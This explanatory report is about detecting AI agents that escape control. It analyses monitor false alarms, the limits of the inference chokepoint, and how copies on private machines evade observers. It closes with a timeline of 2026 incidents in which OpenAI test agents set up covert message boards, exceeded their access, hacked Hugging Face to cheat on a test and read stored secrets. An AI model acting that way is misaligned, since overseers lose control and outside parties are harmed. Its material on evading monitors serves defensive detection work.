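The second, "institutional compromise", comes from a legitimately deployed agent that exceeds its limits. The imagined case is a military logistics system that begins to reroute supplies according to its own assessment of threats. It gives its supervisors acceptable explanations for six months, and they discover the resulting shortages only once fighting starts. A power-seeking agent leaves traces with outsiders because it has to acquire things from them, but the logistics system uses only what the ministry gave it, so the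 best evidence of a problem may be in procurement records and budgets.

The study rates 12 traces on feasibility, which is how reliably an analyst could detect each one with current open-source methods, and on value, which is how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Threat | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report defiant or manipulative behaviour | Both | High | High |
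| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | Both | High | High |
| Traffic to companies that run the most capable models | Power-seeking agent | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that don't match what the system is doing | Institutional compromise | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on new infrastructure | Power-seeking agent | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
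| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show a drift from the institution's aims | Institutional compromise | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | Both | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | Both | High | Medium |
| Weaknesses in a supplier's security, checked before deployment | Institutional compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up infrastructure, such as a preferred cloud provider | Power-seeking agent | Medium | Medium |
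| Odd sequences of decisions, including repetition of training data | Power-seeking agent | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Both | Medium | Low |

The two traces rated high in both columns would be less useful for finding escaped copies than the table implies. The first, transcripts, comes from people who post their conversations with an AI system, and a copy working alone on a stranger's server has no user to post them. The other, excessive thoroughness, is more promising. All three experts interviewed about behaviour thought that outputs were the best way to distinguish an autonomous agent from a person using AI, because human attackers tend to do the minimum while an agent may do far more. But somebody has to see the output first, and if the system is spreading, that person will probably be a victim.

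These ratings are informed guesses. The research took 12 weeks, only four of the interviews informed the chapter on infrastructure, and there was no confirmed loss of control to validate the method against. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They also don't know how many traces survive in practice, or how long they last before someone deletes them.

The study came out on 23 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so later discoveries can partly test its ratings. Researchers found the RubyGems activity in a public code repository, a source the study had rated high for feasibility. This supports the rating, though the agents involved were not hiding copies of themselves on strangers' machines.

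### Why outsiders would struggle to find copies

Copies on new infrastructure would be among the most valuable traces to find, but Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility as low. An analyst without special access can search public directories that match website names to addresses, public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, and some information about who hosts what. These sources cover services that other people are meant to reach, whereas a copy of a model is just a program on somebody's machine. The best evidence of it is in cloud companies' logs, billing records and measurements of network traffic.

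The rating rises to high with regulatory access, a legal power to obtain those private records. An investigator could then see who rented the machine, when its chips became busy and what it connected to. Bollinger and colleagues say that the methods for analysing such records are well established and that the obstacle is getting access to them. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share the data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

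Even so, the high rating may be optimistic. The interviewees warned that a rogue copy would be hard to tell apart from a legitimate one, because both can use the same chips in much the same way. An engineer with experience in security detection described years of attempts to automatically flag unusual server or browser behaviour and said "we never really succeeded at that". Searching for known threats using human-written descriptions worked better. Regulatory access would therefore help most once investigators had something specific to look for, such as an account or a weights file.

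### The inference chokepoint

Bollinger and colleagues have the most confidence in detecting a spreading system by its traffic to the companies that run frontier models, the most capable models available. The study calls these companies the "inference chokepoint" ("inference" means running a trained model). According to a cybersecurity director it interviewed, a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 specialised chips, and some designs need 72 or more, so only a few companies can run one. An agent that depends on such a model must send a request to one of those companies for every step of its reasoning. The director called watching traffic to the companies' addresses "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

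How much of this traffic an outsider can see depends on where the agent runs, and the study distinguishes four arrangements:

- A cloud-hosted agent works inside an organisation's own cloud systems. The organisation and the model provider hold detailed records, but outsiders see almost nothing unless somebody leaks a file or leaves a dashboard open. Some providers let business customers turn off the logging of requests and replies.
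- An embedded agent comes as part of a product that a supplier sells to many organisations. Each client sees a filtered view of its own activity, and only the supplier can compare clients and notice the same fault in all of them.
- A hybrid agent keeps its tools and files on a local machine but sends its reasoning to a hosted model. Anthropic's Claude Code can work this way. Network operators can, in principle, see the machine connecting to the model provider.
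- A fully local agent runs a model with published weights on its operator's own hardware. It sends no requests to a model provider and has no account there, so outsiders see close to nothing.

The chokepoint is most useful for detecting hybrid agents, but so much ordinary software now sends requests to the same companies that a connection alone is weak evidence of one. Bollinger and colleagues accept this and say that only unusual scale or timing would stand out. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, an uncontrolled system is using ten of them, and an automated check flags 90% of those ten and 0.1% of the rest. The check would flag nine of the system's accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. The provider could examine what each account had asked its model to do, but a network operator would have only times and volumes. Providers are therefore much better placed to use the chokepoint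 than the independent monitors for whom the study was written.

Models with published weights are a more serious problem. The director's figures are for frontier models, but an agent can spread with much less hardware. In the replication tests, for example, a Qwen model that needs only one chip produced working copies. A system like that makes no requests to a provider, so nothing passes through the chokepoint.

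Several interviewees doubted that local models pose much of a near-term threat. A software engineer described the reasoning of models running on hardware costing less than $5,000 as "extremely limited", and expected rising prices to push advanced AI further towards large cloud companies. That may well be true of home computers, but many businesses and universities own servers with one or two good chips, which is all the Qwen models needed.

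The chokepoint is still a good place to look for agents that depend on the strongest models, and these agents are probably the most dangerous for now. OpenAI's agents in the 2026 incidents were of this kind. They ran on OpenAI's own models, so the company hosted their reasoning throughout, and anyone there who looked at the right time could have seen the evidence.

### One system, three locations

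An invented example shows how observers lose sight of a system as it moves. A company has trained a model small enough to run on two chips, and an agent using the model starts to act without authorisation inside the company's cluster. It then gets a copy running on a server rented from a cloud provider. From there, copies spread to private machines in small businesses and homes.

| Observer | Developer's cluster | Rented cloud server | Private machines |
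|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, replies, chip use and traffic | At most, a record of a large file leaving | Nothing |
| Cloud provider | Nothing | Account, chip use and traffic | At most, a record of data leaving the rented server |
| Bank or card company | Nothing | A payment to the cloud provider | Nothing |
| Home or office internet provider | Nothing | Nothing | Addresses contacted and volume of data |
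| Owner of the private machine | Nothing | Nothing | Slow performance, heat and a higher electricity bill |
| People and websites the system contacts | Whatever it does to them | Whatever it does to them | Whatever it does to them |

When the model first moves off the developer's computers, the developer can no longer see what it is asked and how it replies, which is the most informative evidence. The model's file is as large as a film collection, but transfers of that size are routine between data centres. The cloud provider now running the model has the best view. It knows that a customer's chips are busy, but it doesn't normally inspect what customers compute, and it has no reason to connect this customer with the developer.

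After the second move, the cloud provider and the bank can no longer see the copies, because nobody is renting anything. The owner of each computer the copies now run on has a small part of the evidence and little idea what it means. A graphics card that draws 350 watts day and night uses about 250 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to show on a household electricity bill. But the bill may not come for weeks, and a family with a teenager who plays computer games already has another explanation for the increase.

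If the agent had left its model behind and called it over the internet, the developer would have kept the fullest view of its behaviour through both moves. Because the agent took the weights with it, only the people and website operators it contacts might be able to see its behaviour at every stage. They can report it to one of several public AI incident databases, but Bollinger and colleagues found that no government or company has committed to investigating the reports.

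## How a signal is recognised as an emergency or missed

A trace becomes a warning only when somebody connects it with an AI system operating outside human control and is confident enough to act. Most traces have a more likely explanation, such as a busy customer, a human intruder or a forgetful member of staff, so people watching for an AI emergency can dismiss a real one or raise an alarm over something harmless. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer real incidents but raises more false alarms.

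### One dangerous run in ten million

Suppose that AI agents carry out 10 million runs a day, each run being one task from start to finish, and that one of those runs is dangerous. An automated monitor checks them all. It catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Every day it raises about

**10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 false alarms**

and, on 99 days out of 100, one true alarm. The monitor is right about 99.9% of the runs, yet only about one in 10,000 of its alarms is real.

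People tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the monitor and forget how rare the danger is, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

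He then worked through an imaginary office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two alarms in three to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. Catching fewer intrusions would reduce the share of real alarms much less. At that same false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still be right in 58% of its alarms. Similarly, improving the AI agent monitor's catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of its alarms that are real. To make even half of them real, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate ten-thousandfold, to one in 10 million.

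Reviewing 10,000 alarms by hand at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or more than 200 people working an eight-hour day. Each would see a real case about once in a working year. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, and concluded that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. He admitted that nobody had run such experiments on computer intrusions. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. Growing use of AI agents would have the same effect if dangerous runs stayed rare.

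A second check removes most false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If every flagged run goes through another check with the same error rates, the 10,000 false alarms fall to ten, which one person could review in under two hours.

| Independent checks | Dangerous runs caught | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Two | 98% | 10 | 9% |
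| Three | 97% | 0.01 | 99% |

It is hard to make two checks err independently. If both read the same log, they are likely to raise false alarms on the same harmless runs, such as a security team's authorised practice attack. If the second check repeats one in ten of the monitor's 10,000 daily false alarms, 1,000 a day remain. Checks that use different kinds of evidence should do better. For example, one could examine the requests an agent sends to its model, and the other could examine the machines the agent contacts. But different companies often hold those records, so the second check may have to wait for another company to answer an email.

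*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. This may be a sensible compromise for an ordinary intruder, but in an AI incident, every hour spent waiting for another signal adds to recognition time, and the containment window may close in the meantime.

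Each alarm is also more likely to be real as an incident grows. With 1,000 dangerous runs a day instead of one, the original monitor would raise 990 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in eleven would be real. That is as good as adding a second independent check, but a system that doubles every seven days takes ten weeks to grow a thousandfold.

### How long a growing system goes unnoticed

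A simple model shows how much easier a spreading system becomes to notice as it grows. Suppose that each day, people have a 0.1% chance of noticing any given copy, independently of the others. A single copy would run for 1,000 days on average before anybody noticed it. With 100 copies running, somebody would notice one about every ten days.

The number of copies follows the growth formula, N0 × 2^(t/d), where N0 is the number at the start and d is the doubling time in days. Adding up the chances of being noticed along that curve gives the probability that nobody has noticed anything by day t:

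**P(unnoticed) = exp(−h × N0 × d × (2^(t/d) − 1) / ln 2)**

The median time to the first detection is the day on which this probability falls to one half. Setting it to one half and solving for t gives

**t = d × log2(1 + (ln 2)² / (h × N0 × d))**

The table applies the formula to a system that starts from one copy.

| Rate at which people notice each copy (h) | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every day |
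|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 per day | 66 days, 690 copies | 12 days, 4,800 copies |
| 0.001 per day | 43 days, 70 copies | 9 days, 480 copies |
| 0.01 per day | 21 days, 8 copies | 6 days, 49 copies |
| 0.1 per day | 5 days, 2 copies | 3 days, 6 copies |

On day 0 the first outside copy is already running, so in a spread incident the containment window has closed before then. The formula gives the size of the clean-up when somebody first notices that one is needed. That size depends a good deal on luck. With a seven-day doubling time and h at 0.001, there is a one-in-twenty chance that somebody notices before day 18, when there are about six copies, and a one-in-twenty chance that nobody has noticed by day 57, when there are about 300.

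Better sensors buy less time than one might expect. A sensor that is k times better multiplies h by k, and it brings the median detection forward by at most

**d × log2 k**

or log2 k doubling times. To see why, write A for (ln 2)² / (h × N0 × d). The time saved is d × log2((1 + A) / (1 + A/k)), and the fraction inside the logarithm is always smaller than k. A tenfold better sensor therefore gains at most 3.3 doubling times, which is 23 days for a system that doubles every week but little more than three days for one that doubles daily. In the table's seven-day column, going from 0.001 to 0.01 saves 22 days. The next tenfold improvement saves only about 16, because there are so few copies left to catch earlier.

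The better sensor does far more to limit the number of copies. At the median, investigators have eight copies to find instead of 70, which could mean a morning of phone calls rather than an international operation. Slowing the copying also gains time directly. At an h of 0.001, lengthening the doubling time from one day to seven delays the median detection from day 9 to day 43, but investigators then have only 70 copies to deal with instead of 480.

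In the model so far, noticing a copy and recognising it are the same event. Suppose only one in ten people who notice a copy realise what it is, and the other nine reinstall the software or dismiss what they saw. The rate of recognition is then a tenth of h. If h is 0.01, the median rises from 21 days to 43, as it would if the sensors were ten times worse. Teaching people what to look for could therefore save as much time as installing better equipment.

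The assumption that copies are independent is the weakest part of the model. Copies of one system are likely to behave alike and end up on similar machines, so whatever hides one may hide them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system has found a kind of device that nobody inspects, making h zero for every copy, and a 50% chance that h is 0.002 for every copy. The average is still 0.001, but half of such incidents would never be detected, however large they grew.

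Similarity between copies can also help investigators. Once they have one copy, they may learn which file, account or instruction to search for and find most of the others within days. The formula gives only the time until the first copy is found. Like the growth formula, it is least reliable when there are very few copies. Rohloff and Basar compared models of computer worms with and without chance, and found that the two differed most at the earliest and latest stages.

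### Looking for growth instead of single alarms

Researchers who studied computer worms had the same problem with false alarms and partly solved it. The internet carries so much stray and hostile traffic that an alarm triggered by a fixed level of traffic will often be false. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) proposed looking at how the traffic grows. A burst of ordinary noise rises and falls back, whereas traffic from a worm that has just begun to spread grows by the same percentage every minute.

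One system for detecting computer worms watches unused internet addresses. Legitimate traffic rarely goes to them, but a worm that tries addresses at random will hit some. Monitors count these attempts and report to a central warning office. If the count stays above twice its normal level for three reports in a row, the office's computers start estimating the growth rate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate as noisy measurements come in. An estimate that settles around a steady positive number suggests a worm, while one that hovers around zero suggests noise.

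The team tested this on simulated outbreaks, with monitors covering about one internet address in 4,000. In the 2003 tests, the method detected a simulated Code Red worm after roughly 200 to 220 minutes, when it had infected 1% to 2% of vulnerable computers. *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2005) improved the estimate by using the logarithm of the counts, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. The improved method detected the worm after 157 minutes, when it had infected 0.3% of vulnerable computers, or about 1,100 machines. The worm reached 80% at minute 400, so defenders would have had about four hours to respond.

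The simulated Code Red worm doubled about every 23 minutes, so the better method gained two or three doublings, or about an hour of useful warning. In the 2003 simulations, Slammer reached 1% of its targets in 45 seconds and most of them within three minutes. Detection at 1% left no time for a person to read the alert, and Zou and colleagues accepted that a worm that fast needed an automatic response.

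The placement of monitors can matter more than how many addresses they cover. In 2005 the team also simulated a worm modelled on Blaster, which scans addresses in order instead of at random. They compared 16 large blocks of monitored addresses with 1,024 small, scattered blocks that covered the same total. While the worm was spreading, the large blocks detected fewer than 0.1% of the infected computers, compared with up to nearly 4% for the small blocks. With the small blocks, the method detected the worm before it had infected 1.3% of its targets. The large blocks gave poor data in many of the runs.

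All these results come from simulations that scaled up the background noise of one real network, which Zou and colleagues called a very rough approximation. They also warned that their growth model might not fit a worm that used several different weaknesses, as an AI agent could. A careful agent might never contact an unused address, because it could look up its targets first. The 2003 paper considered a worm with a ready-made list of 1,000 targets and assumed that the monitors would detect nothing until the worm had finished the list and begun to search at random. An AI agent that kept making new lists would remain undetected by these monitors.

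A company that hosts models could instead look for growth in the number of runs its monitor flags. In the example with 10,000 false alarms a day, the daily count would vary by about 100 either way by chance, so 300 extra alarms would stand out. If a system started with one dangerous run and the number doubled every seven days, it would take about 58 days to produce that many extra alarms. Real counts also vary with weekends, product launches and software updates, so detection would probably take longer.

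Legitimate use of AI agents can grow exponentially, and reports of odd behaviour may rise with it. Growth is therefore good evidence of a spreading system only where legitimate activity is rare or steady. Zou and colleagues could reasonably assume that only a worm would make their monitored traffic grow exponentially, because they monitored addresses that nobody uses.

### Why people misread what they see

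Much of what an uncontrolled agent does looks like the work of a human intruder. It logs in with stolen passwords, searches for files and connects to other machines. Even round-the-clock activity at superhuman speed is weak evidence of an AI agent because, as Bollinger and colleagues note, it is easy to mimic. A simple script can also run all night. A security team that assumes the attacker is human may still protect its own network by fixing the vulnerability and changing the passwords, but never learn that the same agent has access to twenty other networks. Working out whether a state, a criminal group or an undirected AI system is responsible usually comes later.

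Other incidents look like ordinary faults. In the outage at Amazon Web Services, the coding agent that deleted the live environment was working as designed, according to Bollinger and colleagues, so an engineer looking for a malfunction might not have found one. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that staff often dismiss worrying behaviour in released products as "glitches". They are probably right most of the time, which makes the habit hard to break. Tests before release may not show whether such behaviour is only a glitch either, because models in research settings have deceived their evaluators, according to the *Q&A*.

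People also get used to oddities. Axelsson repeats old security lore that a burglar should try to get past an alarm during working hours, when the guards have already heard it go off for nothing. An AI agent can benefit from similar habits without planning to. If it regularly does unexpected but useful things, its supervisors will learn to let unexpected actions pass. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that in these cases monitors should watch how people respond to the agent, not what the agent did. Suppose a manager used to reject one in twenty of an agent's proposals and now rejects none. The agent may have improved, or the manager may have stopped reading the proposals, and the agent's own log would look the same either way.

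An AI system's spread is even harder to recognise when it breaks no rule. A hospital might, for example, let an agent schedule appointments. The agent does this well, so the hospital connects it to the staff rota, then to purchasing and then to payroll, and a manager approves each extension. Two years later the agent decides who works when and what the hospital buys, and nobody remembers how to do either job without it. A monitor for violations would flag nothing, because every log-in was authorised. Bollinger and colleagues found that safety work concentrates on laboratory tests before release, and much less on what happens once a system is running inside an institution.

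Such a situation can become dangerous without any AI system intending it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes "adversarial" loss of control, in which a system tries to undermine human control, from "accidental" loss of control, which arises from the way many systems and institutions interact. One of his examples is a set of AI systems that compete for electricity or money so quickly that people cannot intervene before supplies run short. Each system might be behaving normally when examined alone. To recognise the emergency, somebody would have to assess several systems together, and most organisations do not assign anyone to do this.

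### Whether a clear warning event would come first

A sufficiently dramatic event could remove many of these doubts, but people disagree about whether to expect one. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that no such event would come to make the world agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. AGI means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

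Yudkowsky bases his argument on what a fire alarm does. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

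Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that sceptics will always be able to explain away each sign of approaching AGI. For example, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Leading experts can also misjudge their own field. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who wait for certainty will, in the average case, not act until "it's essentially over".

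This argument concerns long-range forewarning, and only part of it applies to an incident under way. A copy of a model either is or isn't running on a stranger's server, and an investigator with access can find out which in an afternoon. That question is much easier to settle than how far away AGI is. What the copy means will still be arguable, and one engineer may see the start of an escape where another sees a customer's badly configured experiment. The smoke experiment suggests that an engineer among calm colleagues will be slower to speak up than one working alone. Yudkowsky knew of no failed replication of this research but thought it wise to allow for one.

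The first response to an incident also requires far fewer people to agree than a public alarm does. Grace (2021), in a reply published by the research group AI Impacts, takes Yudkowsky to mean that no development will make it common knowledge worldwide that alarm is socially acceptable. Perhaps three people at one company need to agree to close a suspicious account. The lack of a public alarm would matter more once the danger has spread, because the measures needed then are slower and costlier, and governments and many companies must consent to them.

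The Institute for Security and Technology also doubts that an incident will begin dramatically. Its *Q&A* quotes Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly", and Tkeshelashvili describes a model that withholds information, later misleads people and later still acts against their wishes, while appearing normal most of the time. She thinks the most dangerous case is a loss of control too slow for anybody to notice. But the institute is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that officials can assemble a warning from small signs. On its scale of five severity levels, several signs may be converging at level 3, when people can still reverse the situation. At level 4 they start to lose that ability, and the system may be actively concealing what it does. A warning is most useful before level 4, but that is also when the signs are easiest to dismiss.

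Gruetzemacher, by contrast, suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be much easier to detect than lesser ones. He says this in a footnote, without evidence, in a paper that leaves detection out of its scope. The model of a growing system offers some support. If people notice each copy at a rate of 0.001 a day, they will notice one of 1,000 copies about once a day. An incident of that size would be hard to mistake for a few unrelated faults, but it would have to grow that large first.

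Any large and growing incident seems likely to produce a clear event at some stage, because it would affect more and more people. That event is much less certain to come early, and slow institutional dependence might never produce one. The evidence on both points is thin, because nobody has yet confirmed a case of the kind these writers have in mind.

People can also build an alarm instead of waiting for one. Buildings have fire alarms because somebody paid to install them. A reader commenting on Grace's reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, similarly argues that most risks come with no natural alarm, which is bad because creating common knowledge takes resources and nobody has set up a way to do it. Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, says people respond to fire alarms because schools drill them to. An agreed signal, rehearsed in advance, might get staff to act on evidence that would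 otherwise leave them waiting for one another to react.

The number of false alarms people will tolerate depends on what they have to do in response. Yudkowsky could not remember leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a real fire, but people put up with this because going outside takes only a few minutes. Pausing every run that the hypothetical monitor flags would interrupt one harmless run in a thousand, which a company might well accept if the next check took seconds. Shutting down a data centre after each flag would be a mistake 9,999 times out of 10,000.

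## How long detection took in the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI found out nine days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had noticed the intruder, locked it out and gone to the police, without knowing that OpenAI was involved. This incident has the fullest public record of any AI agent incident in 2026, so most of what outsiders can measure about detection comes from it and the problems that led up to it.

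In the table, "recognised by the developer" means that the company running the agents understood what they had done. Blank cells are unknown dates.

| Incident (2026) | Onset | First noticed by anyone | Recognised by the developer | Affected party told | Public told | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents set up a message board and get onto the internet | 12 May | About 26 May | By 20 July | OpenAI's own systems | 5 August | A team inside OpenAI |
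| OpenAI agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts | 13 May | By August | By August | | August, with more in September | OpenAI's later investigation, then an independent researcher |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal software server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | OpenAI's own systems | 5 August | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face's monitoring |
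| Wider takeover of OpenAI's research systems | 9 July | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's own systems | By 5 August | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | | | | | September | |
| Personal data breach reported to Spain's regulator | | | | | By 16 September | |
| Outside attacker's agents at Chainalysis | | | | 30 October (customers) | 30 October | |
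| Autonomous agent at Perplexity and two other companies | | | | | December | Perplexity |

### Warning signs from April to July

OpenAI's agents had been breaking the rules inside the company for weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI, the first file that agents are known to have left on an internal software server dates from 20 April. The server supplied approved software to agents in separate, sealed-off environments, and many of them could reach it. On 8 May, an agent whose training task was impossible without the internet tried to get online through the server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and wrote their own, and they began using the server as a message board.

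By 26 May, agents had accessed the internet without permission. At about the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed both this access and the message board, two weeks after the first message. That delay was reasonably short, given that nobody was looking for this activity. But OpenAI describes no action in response, and another 55 days passed before the company connected its agents with Hugging Face.

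Those weeks mattered because OpenAI kept training models while the board was up. On 11 June it began to train an experimental model designed to be highly persistent, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. The new model could read what its predecessors had left on the server. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. In one of the runs that produced the experimental model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. This model later carried out most of the attack. Besides losing time, a slow response to an early sign can therefore make the later incident worse.

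On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the server. This time a security tool raised an alert within a day, on 27 June, about unusual network activity, and OpenAI staff traced it to a test of hacking ability. They also saw that the agents were using the server to leave messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, which would make almost any alarm easy to explain.

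Staff responded only after the agents sent the server so much traffic on 4 July that it stopped working. When they went to repair it the next day, they found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' access. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The staff had treated the episode as a software flaw and fixed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found and shut down the agents' messaging in early July. These accounts could both be true if the people who shut it down never explained it to those leaders. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July (all times here are in Coordinated Universal Time, UTC), but agents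 were on the internet again less than two days later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

### Five days in July

The tests that restarted on 7 July used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI had never received a correct answer from any model for 198 of these tasks. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some of them found one another. OpenAI says that 93% of the tasks these agents discussed were among the 198.

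The best outside account of what happened next is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that tens of thousands of agents had started work in the new tests. One of them set up a second message board late on 8 July. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

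The agents first used Hugging Face accounts whose passwords or keys were already exposed on the internet. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, they obtained internal data from Hugging Face's own systems. At 16:07 they ran their first command there, and in under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator access across several groups of servers. The share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% during the day, as agents already running read about the attack and joined.

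The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later established that the only customer content they reached was in five datasets of solutions to hacking tests and some search records. The agents also used a test server that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, and an account at another outside service that OpenAI does not name. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues broadly agree, but think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test would be marked and were less interested in the answers.

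Much of the attack then stopped by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including its most important coordinators, ended at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them unexpectedly. Nobody has suggested that this was a response to the attack, since OpenAI did not know about it. The effect shows in the number of actions Hugging Face recovered for each day, which fell from 7,677 on the Saturday to 3,892 on the Sunday and 1,130 on the Monday, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

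### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face cut off the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July and asked Modal to shut the intruder out of the customer's test server. The last action in the company's reconstruction came at 14:14 that day, about two days and ten hours after the agents got in. Hugging Face has not published the hour it first noticed them, but detection took at most that long.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the company's own use of AI for detecting the break-in. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise of security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the break-in. According to noze's summary of the company's fuller timeline of 27 July, several layers of the security system had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had raised their priority or put them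 together in time. Both accounts can be true if the software combined the signals late.

The number of actions was part of the difficulty. In timeline extracts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and says that these failures hid the successful path. The weekend may also have slowed detection. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that it did not have round-the-clock cover on 11 July.

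Understanding the attack took longer than noticing it because the commercial AI models Hugging Face first asked to analyse the records unexpectedly refused. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, whose published weights it could run on its own machines, and then finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs would have found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

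By 16 July, Hugging Face had correctly recognised that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it still did not know which model the system used or who was running it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days later. Attribution had not been necessary to block the intruder, but it was necessary to stop the agents themselves, because only OpenAI could do that.

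Some agents kept trying for a while after losing access. Wijk and colleagues quote one that assumed the cause was maintenance and decided to wait, and another that posted on the message board that its stolen key no longer worked.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI learned of the attack from public reports. On 17 July (16 July, according to Willison), it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI already had the complete record of the attack at the time.

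At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual activity on its research systems. Agents in the hacking tests, including some that ran on a different experimental model, were now taking over those systems. Some used access codes and other material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the chain of events at Hugging Face. The alert later led to the discovery of what had happened there, but nobody connected the two that day.

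Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. That was quick by the standards of the previous two months and would look excellent against a human intruder, but agents work faster. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the security tool that had raised the alert, and created a new administrator account for themselves.

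On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login details among files from the outside account that the agents had been using, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the logins because its attacker had stolen them. It also had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Each company had part of the explanation, and they connected the parts only because OpenAI got in touch about what it thought was a different problem.

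| Interval in the Hugging Face case | Length |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet → they obtain internal Hugging Face data | 3 days 5 hours |
| They obtain internal data → last action before lockout | 2 days 10 hours |
| Last action → OpenAI's alert | 5 days 22 hours |
| OpenAI's alert → OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 5½ hours |
| Agents reach the internet → OpenAI's alert | 11 days 12 hours |

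If the agents had stopped after 13 July, they would not have triggered the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI might have learnt of its part in the attack only when Hugging Face followed up the server name. A system that stopped once it had achieved its goal could therefore have gone undetected by its developer for much longer.

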